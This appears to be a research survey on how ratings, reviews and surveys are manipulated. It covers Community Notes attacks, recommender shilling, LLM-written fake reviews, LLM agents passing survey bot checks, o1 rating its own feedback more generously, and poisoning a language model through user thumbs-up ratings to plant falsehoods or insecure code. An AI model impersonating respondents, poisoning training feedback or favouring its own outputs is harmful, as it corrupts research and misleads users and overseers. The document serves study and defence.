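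In the simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes as a person with an assigned viewpoint would. The model then estimated viewpoints for these accounts ranging from −0.4 to 0.4. One owner could therefore control accounts that appear to be long-standing opponents, and the model would count their shared support for a note as agreement between camps. This weakness comes from inferring viewpoints from ratings, which any bridging system of this kind has to do.

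Accounts with very little history have a related advantage. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* points out that the penalties pull a new rater's estimated viewpoint towards zero, so the model treats the rater as neutral. In the worked example, 100 Helpful ratings from raters at zero would give the note a score of 0.57, the same as support from both camps.

Selvam and colleagues then estimated how many added ratings would push the quality score past 0.40 for each note less than two weeks old, whose status X had not yet locked. They chose the most effective rating at every step. They did this twice, once with added raters limited to the range the simulated accounts had reached, and once with the full range found among real users.

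| Notes with a quality score below | Share needing fewer than 10 ratings (viewpoints −0.4 to 0.4) | Share needing fewer than 10 ratings (viewpoints −1 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 (X's "Not Helpful" level) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The abstract gives 10.7%, but 7.0% better reflects what the simulated accounts could do. With either figure, the vulnerable notes are mostly near the threshold. Few notes in the lowest quarter are vulnerable, so about one in seven in the second quarter must be, even with the narrower range. The simulated accounts could not push notes that raters had clearly rejected over the threshold.

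Some of the below-median notes may be accurate but lack support from one camp, so an attack that published them would do less harm than the percentages suggest.

The estimated cost is about $30 per note. Ten accounts each need a verified phone number at $3 a month, and ten ratings take perhaps 50 cents' worth of time. Accounts must also be at least six months old. The estimate leaves out the work of building rating histories. If each account rated 100 notes by hand, that would add about $50 at the same 5 cents per rating. An attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes, which would lower the cost per note.

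### When a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a negative rating can sometimes improve a note's score. The line picture shows how.

The note with 100 Helpful ratings from viewpoint −0.5 and a score of 0.28 has all its points at one place on the left of the chart. The fitted line slopes upward to the left because the model attributes part of the support to shared viewpoint. If that were the explanation, people further to the left should like the note at least as much.

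Now a rater at −1 marks it "Not Helpful". This low point at the far left pulls that end of the line down. The line pivots around the hundred ratings at −0.5, so it rises everywhere to their right, including at zero, where its height is the quality score. The score rises from 0.28 to 0.31. Four such ratings would raise it to just past 0.40.

The dissenter's rating weakens the evidence that the note's supporters were only backing their own side, so the model attributes more of their support to the note's quality.

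A negative rating helps more than a positive one from the same rater only if the rater is more extreme than the existing crowd, on the same side, and the crowd's viewpoints are tightly clustered. For a crowd averaging −0.5 and a new rater at −1, the standard deviation of the crowd's viewpoints must be below about 0.5. Even then, a different rating may raise the score more. In the example, a Helpful rating from someone at +1 would lift it to 0.36. Selvam and colleagues say that a "Not Helpful" vote is the best choice only in rare cases, so the effect is mainly a sign that the score can move in a direction no rater intended.

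### Safeguards around the model

Those percentages describe the core model alone, and X also runs other checks. One looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and can drop their ratings or recompute the scores without them. Another recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then falls short must gather more ratings. Both checks are more likely to catch a set of accounts that is reused on many notes.

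X also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. This does little against accounts that already pose as both sides. New ratings may be a stronger defense, because a note that becomes visible attracts ratings from people who had not seen it before, and an attacker would have to keep outvoting them. Selvam and colleagues tested the model without these safeguards, so how often an attack would survive them is unknown.

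As part of the same work, X deployed a filter based on solicited ratings, which come from people X chose to ask. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also requests ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. The filter recomputes a note's score from the solicited ratings only. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note as Helpful.

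Asking randomly chosen raters about each note is meant to stop attackers from choosing where their accounts vote. If X asks a random 1% of raters, an attacker needs around 100 accounts to expect one invitation. Ten false ratings in the solicited sample would therefore take about 1,000 accounts, and the phone numbers would cost $3,000 a month instead of $30. X could also make accounts more expensive or raise the threshold, but Selvam and colleagues argue that those measures would exclude honest contributors or delay good notes.

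The hundredfold figure comes from their cost formula, not a trial of the filter. It also depends on X inviting people at random. If attackers could raise their chance of an invitation, such as by being unusually active, they would need fewer accounts. Honest people who answer requests may also differ from those who ignore them, so the solicited score can have its own selection bias.

The filter keeps notes from gaining Helpful status, so it seems not to protect a good note whose score false ratings have lowered. Selvam and colleagues found that many Helpful notes could lose their status after a few hostile ratings. X allows only a small margin before it removes a note, in some cases waiting until the score falls below 0.39.

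### Suppressing notes

Truong and colleagues studied this kind of attack across the whole system. They simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes of known quality, then ran X's open-source algorithm on about 1.8 million simulated ratings. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's assumptions, so it should have scored notes more accurately than it would with real people. But it left at least 30% of the helpful notes unpublished even in a baseline with no dishonest raters.

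In the coordinated version of the attack, dishonest raters voted down helpful notes from one side and rated everything else normally. The damage to that side's notes became visible once these raters made up about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted. The share of targeted notes it published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while notes from the other side were almost unaffected.

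Raters who attacked helpful notes from both sides broke the system in even smaller numbers, at about 12%, without coordinating. Community Notes tries to filter out such raters by removing those who match a note's final status less than two thirds of the time. This worked well while they were rare, but beyond 12% they had changed enough final statuses that their ratings matched often enough to pass.

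Selection bias among honest raters made the attack easier. The simulations varied how polarized honest raters were and whether they chose notes mostly from their own side, mostly from the other side, or regardless of side. Depending on the combination, 5% to 19% of raters had to be dishonest before 90% of the targeted helpful notes went unpublished. The attack was hardest when honest raters were unpolarized and chose notes regardless of side. Unrepresentative raters and dishonest ones, which a correction might treat as separate problems, therefore compound each other here.

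A real campaign would probably concentrate on certain notes, where a modest group can be a large share of the raters, so it might not need a fifth of all raters. In X's data from June 2025, a fifth would be 230,000 of the 1.15 million people who had rated notes. The simulated attackers had the unrealistic advantage of always knowing which notes were truly helpful.

At least some of this happens on the live system. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported in Columbia Journalism Review on a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers. After a note refuted one of its claims on X and gained Helpful status, the channel asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About 24 hours later, the note lost that status. Reporters found at least twenty other similar appeals by this channel or a second one. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused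 the change, and some of them may have sincerely disliked the note. It is still coordination, and X could not detect it by looking for fake accounts.

### Giving more weight to raters with a good record

If the problem is that all raters have equal influence once the model has removed viewpoint, an obvious remedy is to give more weight to trustworthy raters, but the choice of how to measure trustworthiness matters a great deal. A standard statistical approach gives more weight to people whose ratings the model predicts accurately. Goyal, Arora and Goel, who developed the quality-sensitive version of the model, found that this rewards the wrong people. Strict partisans are very predictable, so on real data the weights rose sharply with how extreme a rater was.

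*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* instead multiplies the note's quality by a sensitivity number for each rater:

rating = overall mean + leniency + (sensitivity × note's quality) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rater's sensitivity is high if their ratings, after the adjustment for leniency and viewpoint, rise and fall with the quality of the notes. It starts at 1 and changes as evidence accumulates. On 45 million real ratings from May to October 2024, most raters stayed close to 1, and only the lowest 1% fell below 0.48.

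The method detects careless or purely partisan raters well. When the researchers replaced the ratings of 1,000 active raters with party-line votes, coin flips or a constant "Helpful", those raters' average sensitivity dropped to 0.475, compared with 1.00 for the other raters.

Coordinated suppression was harder to stop. The researchers formed 100 groups of real raters, all with at least 50 ratings behind them. Each group gave "Not Helpful" ratings to highly rated notes from the other side, and each of these notes already had at least 200 ratings. The paper reports that the new model cut the damage by 8% to 39%, but it measures damage as the square of how far a score moved. Taking square roots gives the typical movement itself, in standard deviations of note quality:

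| Raters in each group | Notes attacked | Movement, standard model | Movement, weighted model | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 965 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 20 | 1,854 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 40 | 3,429 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 80 | 5,908 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 17% |

That improvement is real but small, because the attackers had genuine histories of ordinary ratings, which their false ratings only partly outweighed. Using reputations also gives people a reason to build them dishonestly, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter for recommenders has the same weakness.

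### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Recommender systems also adjust for who is rating, but they predict what each person will like, whereas Community Notes uses viewpoints to produce one score for everybody. An attacker can create accounts whose histories resemble those of the people they want to reach, as in Yan and Van Roy's example of copied profiles.

Researchers call this a shilling attack. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the first discussion of it to 2002. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes two simple versions. In both, each fake account gives the target item the highest or lowest possible rating and rates some other items as camouflage. In the "random" attack, the camouflage ratings follow the distribution of all ratings on the site. In the "average" attack, they follow the distribution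 for each item, which looks more natural but requires the attacker to know more.

Such fixed recipes leave a recognizable pattern. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers therefore moved towards optimization, in which a program searches for the fake profiles that would do the most damage to a stand-in copy of the recommender.

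In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier attacks usually needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of all users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million. Their attack exploits the way recommenders link items that the same people choose. Getting a recommender to show people an item far from their tastes is much harder than getting it to show one that suits them, so the attack pairs the unwanted item with a popular one. If enough profiles contain both, the recommender shows the unwanted item to people who fit the popular one.

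They tested this on four public datasets (Amazon books, Amazon arts products, Steam games and MovieLens films) and three types of recommender. They measured the share of targeted real users whose top 20 recommendations included the promoted item after the attack. On the Amazon books data, with one of the recommenders and fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users, the share was 1.14%, compared with zero for the closest earlier method. With half as many fake accounts, the share fell to 0.38%, and the earlier method's share was still zero.

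One user in 88 is a modest audience, though it could be worth paying for on a large site. Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker has part of the site's data, and they say they did not test the attack against a full set of the registration checks and bot detectors that a real seller would face. They warn that profiles always containing the same pair of items could give the attack away. The percentages can also mislead, since 0.05% of the 6,000 users in MovieLens, the smallest dataset, is three accounts.

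An optimization program generated these profiles without a language model. Each profile is only a list of items, so fluent text wouldn't improve it. Language models could matter more when a recommender also uses text that users write.

### Testing a recommender that corrects for selection bias

None of Mao and colleagues' three recommenders corrects for selection bias with inverse-probability weighting or a doubly robust estimator. Cheng and colleagues' review separates deliberate attacks from unintentional defects such as sparse, noisy or unbalanced data. That division is sensible for a review, but a recommender that corrects for bias in honest ratings while under attack belongs in both categories.

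A calculation with invented numbers suggests why the combination could behave differently from either part. Suppose 1,000 people hear a song. Half would give it five stars and half one star, so its true average is 3.0. People rate 10% of the songs they love but 1% of those they dislike, so the site receives 50 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings. The plain average is 4.6. Inverse-probability weighting counts each five-star rating as 10 people and each one-star rating as 100, which recovers the true average of 3.0.

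| False ratings added | Plain average | Corrected average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.64 | 3.00 |
| 5 five-star | 4.67 | 3.10 |
| 5 one-star | 4.33 | 2.33 |

Five false one-star ratings move the corrected average by 0.67, more than twice as far as they move the plain one. The correction gives more weight to the rarer kind of rating, which here is the kind a rival would want to fake. The plain average is still further from the truth after either attack, but its error now comes from both the uncorrected bias in who rates and the fake ratings.

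Testing whether this happens in a full recommender would require data in which some people rated items that researchers had picked at random. Those ratings are free of selection bias and can serve as the truth. Without them, researchers could measure only how far the attack moved the predictions, and could not determine whether the corrected system remained more accurate than an uncorrected one. The theoretical bounds for collaborative filtering also measure only how far predictions move.

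The researchers would then train the same recommender several ways on the ordinary ratings: with no correction, with inverse-probability weights, with a doubly robust method, and with a cap on the largest weights. They should attack each version with the same number of fake accounts. ShillingREC, the library Cheng and colleagues released, implements basic attacks, but those aren't tailored to the correction. The test should also include an attacker who knows which ratings get large weights and fakes ratings of that kind.

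The researchers should run each attack both with weights fixed beforehand and with weights refitted afterwards, since refitting offset part of the attack in Kim's audit. For the doubly robust version, they would have to decide whether false ratings also reach the data that train its quality model. In a deployed system the false ratings normally would, so one set of fake accounts could corrupt both models the method relies on.

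## Experiments with machine-generated feedback

Unlike those fake recommender profiles, fake reviews, survey answers and chats with a bot have to read as if a person wrote them. Language models can write such text cheaply, and they may also help fakes match the behavior a correction assumes for honest users.

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists the prices that OpenAI charged developers in 2023 and 2024. If each review has 30 words and the model needs a few hundred words of instructions and product details to write it, a thousand reviews would have cost about $1.10 with GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 and about 10 cents with GPT-4o mini in July 2024. Even the older price is tiny compared with the price of the accounts that post the reviews, such as the $3 a month for a verified phone number in the Community Notes estimate. Cheap text therefore helps a manipulator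 most where a platform relies on the text to decide who is genuine.

### Telling machine-written reviews from human ones

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more. Each of 288 British adults then judged whether each of the 50 reviews was real. They were right 50.8% of the time, close to chance. They called most reviews real, so they recognized 66% of the real ones but only 36% of the fakes.

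Seven language models did no better on the same reviews. Their accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%, and they caught about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 labelled every review as real. The o1 model judged each of its own 25 reviews three times and answered "fake" in only one of the 75 judgments.

People distrusted praise, so the more stars a review gave, the more likely they were to call it fake, whether or not it was. Fake complaints therefore passed more easily than fake praise, which helps a seller attacking a rival more than one promoting its own product.

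This was a small test of one model's writing. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36. Meng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but a comparison of 25 of each would miss all but large differences. The participants also had only about 12 seconds per review and no information about who had posted it.

Software built to detect machine-written text does much better, at least on longer documents. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews of scientific papers, including reviews written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commercial detector Pangram flagged more than 90% of the reviews that models had written with little or no human input, and none of the human ones. GPTZero, also commercial, caught more than 97% but raised some false alarms. Open-source detectors failed on newer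 models and varied prompts.

*Gen-Review* (2025) got a better result with the detector Binoculars, which caught every machine-written peer review in the paper's dataset, so detection performance probably depends a lot on which models and prompts produced the text. Binoculars also flagged some reviews that people had submitted, and nobody knows whether those were false alarms or the reviewers had used a chatbot.

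It's unclear how far these results apply to product reviews. The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30 words, which gives a detector very little text to analyze. Lerman and colleagues describe the research on detecting machine-written product reviews as mixed. Some studies found such reviews more readable but less specific and less emotional than human ones, while others found that neither people nor language models could tell the two apart.

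Detectors are also a poor test for false ratings, because they estimate who wrote a review and not whether it reports a real experience. Pangram and GPTZero both flagged a substantial share of reviews that people had written and a model had only polished. A customer with weak English might ask a chatbot to tidy an honest complaint, and a platform that deleted it would lose a genuine rating. If such customers differ from the rest, the deletions add selection bias. Detectors would also miss a fake review that a paid human wrote.

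### Language models as survey respondents

Survey answers resemble ratings more than reviews do, because most are choices from a fixed list. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini that answers a survey as an invented person. Each person has an age, income, education, state and political party, and the agent records its answers to keep later ones consistent with them.

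Westwood gave 300 of these invented people 20 attention checks each, the questions survey companies use to screen out careless respondents and simple bots. They made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts. None claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, so the kind of impossible question that caught 18% of respondents in the Pew survey would have caught none of them. A completed survey cost about five cents.

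Westwood then added an instruction to favor one party while still reporting the invented person's own party accurately. The Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The mix of stated parties hardly changed.

That matters for corrections because pollsters often weight respondents by party. Suppose a poll has 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, and 95% of each group back their own candidate, so the weighted estimate is a tie. Then 50 machine respondents are added, and all of them choose the Republican.

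| Stated party of the 50 fakes | Republican share, unweighted | Republican share, weighted by party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fakes | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 25 Democrats, 25 Republicans | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 50 Democrats | 52.4% | 54.3% |

Weighting does nothing against fakes who match the population, and it nearly doubles the effect of fakes who all claim to be Democrats. (These are invented numbers. Westwood assigned parties at random and didn't test a weighted poll.)

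Westwood also calculated how many fake responses it would have taken to change the results of real polls. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. Pushing the new leader's advantage beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. These numbers are low partly because the race was close, and an attacker would still need accounts that the polling company invited. Westwood thinks polls that recruit by postal address are probably immune.

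### Objections and a larger test

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) responded in *Reply to Westwood*, which was rejected by the journal that published Westwood's study. They argue that Westwood treats three cases as one: people who use a chatbot to help them answer, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that remain in a survey panel undetected. Westwood showed the second, but the third is much harder because panel companies track each account's devices, history and behavior over many surveys.

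This seems right, and the same distinction applies between a replay on Arena's logs and an attack on the live site. The critics' complaint that nobody can check the results because Westwood withheld the code is weaker, because Westwood posted the code for generating and analyzing the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into a survey website. One of the five critics works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it.

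Prolific also funded a study of how often this happens in practice. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. In a validation test, Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The flagged answers were mostly poor, while chatbots that took the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure, so the researchers suspect the flagged answers came from older scripted bots. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders can't examine the checker.

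Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a more open test. They wrote a survey with 12 detection tests and gave it to 211 people in person, so that they knew how often real humans fail. Seven of the tests turned out to be useless, either because AI agents passed them or because too many humans didn't. These are the shares of respondents who failed at least one of the other five:

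| Source | Failed at least one test |
| --- | --- |
| People, in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

The platform figures are higher than those in Prolific's study, which recruited only people with high approval ratings. The platform figures aren't counts of AI agents, because a person who looks up an answer and pastes it in can fail too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants in one pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. People paid to answer dishonestly may be a bigger problem than AI agents or pasting. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for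 Psychological Science, describes social networks where people trade advice on getting into surveys, and respondents abroad who look like bots because they speak little English.

Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could pass their tests. Six experts who didn't know the tests all failed. A seventh, who knew every test and could practice on the survey, built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 per survey, while a participant would earn $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody would make money this way.

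That is reassuring about fraud for profit, but not about manipulation, where the goal is to change the estimate. In any of Westwood's seven polls, 52 fakes would be enough to change the leader. At $6.23 each, they would cost $324, plus the cost of accounts. Few attackers could rehearse on the exact survey, though, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests for that reason.

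They also tried to show that such respondents shift results. The survey's last question asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed a test gave it an average of 2.47, and those who passed gave it 1.04. Removing those who failed lowered MTurk's average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the 0.85 average of people who answered in person. But some of those removed may have used AI and sincerely seen nothing wrong with it, in which case deleting their answers would remove a real opinion.

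### Patterns that show up in bulk

Fake respondents can each pass every check and still look unrealistic as a group. None of Westwood's invented people under 30 owned a home, while 94% of those over 65 did. As a group they knew 75% of state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high. On a questionnaire about wanting to see society thrown into chaos, the model never endorsed two of the items under any persona. Westwood had no human sample for comparison and leaves the search for such statistical signatures to future work.

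*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review article, also reports that models' answers to questionnaires can be less spread out than people's. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that model-written answers were more uniform and more positive than answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed, particularly about social groups. Westwood found that the agent's written answers differed a great deal from one another, but answers can vary in wording and still cover a narrow range of opinion.

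Models may also supply the answer that a researcher seems to want. Westwood used synthetic respondents to repeat an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. Their support for a strike was 34 points lower for a democracy, compared with 9 points lower among people in an earlier replication. When asked, the agent guessed the study's purpose in at least 84% of trials. An operator who surveys users about an "improved" chatbot could have the same problem.

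A model's ratings can be biased even without an instruction to favor anyone. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, collected written comments on 90 student answers in an introductory programming course. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments and o1 wrote 90. Three researchers, who didn't know who had written each comment, scored all 360 from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether the comment identified a mistake and whether it gave away the answer. Then o1 scored them on the same criteria.

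The researchers gave o1's comments an average score of 8.5, compared with about 7.9 for the teaching assistants' comments. But o1 scored its own comments higher than the researchers did, and the teaching assistants' comments lower. Two researchers gave the same score on a given criterion about 79% of the time, while a researcher and o1 did so about 69% of the time.

Part of that gap may come from training, since the researchers had three rounds of practice together and o1 had none, but lack of practice alone wouldn't obviously explain why o1's errors favored its own work. The experiment can't show whether o1 favors its own writing or any writing in that style. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5's feedback more generously than human experts did, so the bias may extend to related models.

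Every answer in thumbs data comes from a model, so a bias towards one family of models would favor some answers over others, but a general bias towards machine writing wouldn't. A paid tester who lets a chatbot do the rating could unintentionally raise the scores of models in that chatbot's family, and on a leaderboard this would look like a real preference.

### A click has no text

Most of these methods need more information than a thumbs-up, which is a single click. Detectors need prose, attention checks need answers, and the most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests was based on how respondents typed. The operator also has the preceding conversation, but honest users paste machine-written text into chatbots too, so a machine-written prompt is weak evidence that a rating is fake. That leaves the account's history and the timing of its clicks, but few users give enough ratings to show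 a pattern.

A language model could also hold ordinary conversations and rate them as often as the correction assumes people do. No published experiment seems to have tried this, so the following example is an inference from the formulas. Of 10,000 answers, 70% are good, and users give feedback at Morandi and Viswanathan's default rates, 7% when satisfied and 17.5% when dissatisfied. An attacker adds 2,500 conversations and gives feedback at the same rates, but poses as a user who is satisfied only 20% of the time.

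| | Conversations | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest users | 10,000 | 490 | 525 | 70% |
| With 2,500 imitation conversations | 12,500 | 525 | 875 | 60% |
| With 385 thumbs-down and nothing else | 10,385 | 490 | 910 | 57% |

The second and last rows use the same number of false clicks and hold the complaint ratio at 2.5, but the last row moves the estimate slightly further with far fewer conversations. Imitating users therefore doesn't give the attacker more influence over the estimate, but it does help hide the attack. The cruder accounts rate every conversation and never approve, while the imitation accounts rate 15% of theirs and sometimes approve, so they look to the operator like a new group of customers who are harder to please.

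### When false ratings also train the model

In the cases discussed so far, false feedback only distorted a measurement. Many operators also use feedback to train the next version of their model, and Hillel and colleagues studied what a dishonest user could do to that model. Their attacker can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like any user, but can't edit the model's answers or the training data. The attacker asks questions that lead the model to state a falsehood some of the time, then approves the answers that contain it.

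In the main experiment, they trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from an attacker trying to plant the false claim that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. The model chose the false statement over a correct one in 5% of tests before the training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed around 60%, so an operator who ran only a routine benchmark wouldn't have noticed the change.

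The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With false financial news, training on 100 false ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. False ratings that make up 1% of the total can move a plain average by only about one point. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training is different because the false ratings all move the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them. This is another case of the thin-topic problem, since nobody else was rating answers about wags and the attacker supplied all the evidence on that topic.

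Two hundred ratings is still a lot from one person, about as many as all 372 developers in the Google study left in total. An operator who checked ratings per account would probably notice, but an attacker could spread the ratings over many accounts.

The effects were much weaker when the model wrote an answer instead of choosing one. For the invented animal and the false news, it went back to its original answers even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were false. With 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. Code was the exception. After the attacker used 200 of 2,000 ratings to approve programs that skip a standard security check, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it something that contradicts what it has already learned.

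The result also depends on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for written answers. They call these effects comparable, but 11% is far below 51%. They tested only small open models and couldn't examine any safeguards that commercial operators may have.

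If an operator uses ratings both to train the model and to measure its quality, the attacker's 200 thumbs-up train the model to repeat the falsehood and also raise the quality estimate for the conversations in which it appeared. Later users who ask about the subject may not recognize the error, and might well approve of a confident answer. An anchor set would reveal the damage only if it happened to include a question on that subject.

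## What observation of review platforms shows

Researchers who study a live platform almost never know which ratings are false, whereas the researchers in those experiments had made the false ratings themselves. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, describe one exception. In February 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, some of whom were the books' own authors and publishers.

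Without such accidents, selection bias and manipulation are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same rating patterns. In *Fraud detection in online consumer reviews*, Hu, Liu and Sambamurthy (2011) put each item's ratings in date order for about 6,500 books, DVDs and videos on Amazon with more than 100 ratings each. The average fell as ratings accumulated. Selection bias would explain this if fans buy first and ordinary customers later. Manipulation would also explain it, because a publisher needs only a few false ratings while a book is new, which is when ratings affect sales most. Hu and colleagues argue that differences in taste can't be the whole cause, but the decline doesn't show how much selection bias and manipulation each contributed.

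Better designs look for a place where the motive to cheat varies and the honest customers stay roughly the same.

### Hotels with a motive to cheat

Mayzlin and colleagues compared reviews of the same 2,931 American hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months, so a fake review there cost much more.

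The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but that gap alone is weak evidence of cheating because TripAdvisor's users may just be harder to please. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap was larger for hotels where somebody had more reason to cheat. Harsher users would raise the share of bad reviews at every hotel on TripAdvisor, so their effect cancels out when hotels are compared.

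They used two sources of motive. A hotel gains from bad reviews of the hotel next door, and a small owner risks less than a big one. An owner with 41 hotels who fakes a review for one of them helps only that hotel, but exposure could hurt all 41. These are the estimated effects on the TripAdvisor–Expedia gap:

| Feature | Kind of review | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
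| Another hotel within half a kilometre | One or two stars | +3.0 |
| A neighbour is independent, not part of a chain | One or two stars | +1.7 |
| A neighbour's owner has several hotels | One or two stars | −2.5 |
| The hotel itself is independent | Five stars | +2.4 |
| The hotel's own owner has several hotels | Five stars | −3.1 |

On TripAdvisor, a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner would have about six more bad reviews out of 120 than an isolated hotel. An independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. Adding six one-star reviews to 120 reviews that average 3.52 would lower the average to 3.40.

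The evidence for fake bad reviews is stronger than the evidence for fake five-star reviews. Selection bias would explain the bad reviews only if guests disliked a hotel because of who owns the building next door, and if TripAdvisor's users felt this more than Expedia's. Adding controls for hotel type, age and location did not shrink the effect of having a neighbour. Selection bias could more easily explain the five-star results, since TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more. Those estimates fell by about half when the researchers added the controls, and the one for independent hotels was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for tastes for the ten largest chains.

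Some of the estimates are also imprecise. The 1.7-point estimate for an independent neighbour, for example, has a standard error of 0.9. Some effects were smaller when the researchers replaced Expedia with the booking site Orbitz.

The method detects only differences in cheating between kinds of hotel. If every hotel had posted ten fake reviews of itself on TripAdvisor, the comparison would have missed them all, so the figures of six and seven are not estimates of how many reviews were fake.

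### Inside a market for fake reviews

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, directly identified Amazon sellers who were recruiting paid reviewers in private Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 they counted about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews.

Sellers asked group members to buy a product on Amazon, wait about ten days and post a detailed five-star review, preferably with photos. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a commission, typically around $6. They accepted only reviewers in the United States who had already reviewed other products.

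Research assistants picked posts from these groups, searched Amazon for the advertised products, and recorded when each seller's requests started and stopped. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they collected about 1,500 products. The median product had already been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Earlier campaigns that the researchers didn't see may have contributed to that.

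During the campaigns, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and their average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Sales rose from around 16 to 20 units a week. The higher ratings lasted only two to four weeks, but the extra sales lasted longer.

When the campaigns ended, sales fell and the average rating dropped below where it had started. One-star reviews became more common, particularly for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after the campaigns ended, more than 20% of these products' new reviews had one star. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the products were poor and buyers felt cheated.

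That is probably right, but it complicates any correction, because the fake reviews changed who bought the product and what they expected of it. He and colleagues acknowledge that some buyers may have given one star to pull an inflated average back down. In that case, honest ratings partly reflect the earlier fakery, and deleting every fake rating would still not recover the ratings the product would have received without manipulation.

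Sellers also cut prices and bought advertising during their campaigns, so the rise in sales isn't all due to the reviews. To isolate the reviews' effect, the researchers used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting around that time and got little benefit from the recruiting. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 whose sellers had recruited at other times, after matching the two sets on age, ratings and number of reviews.

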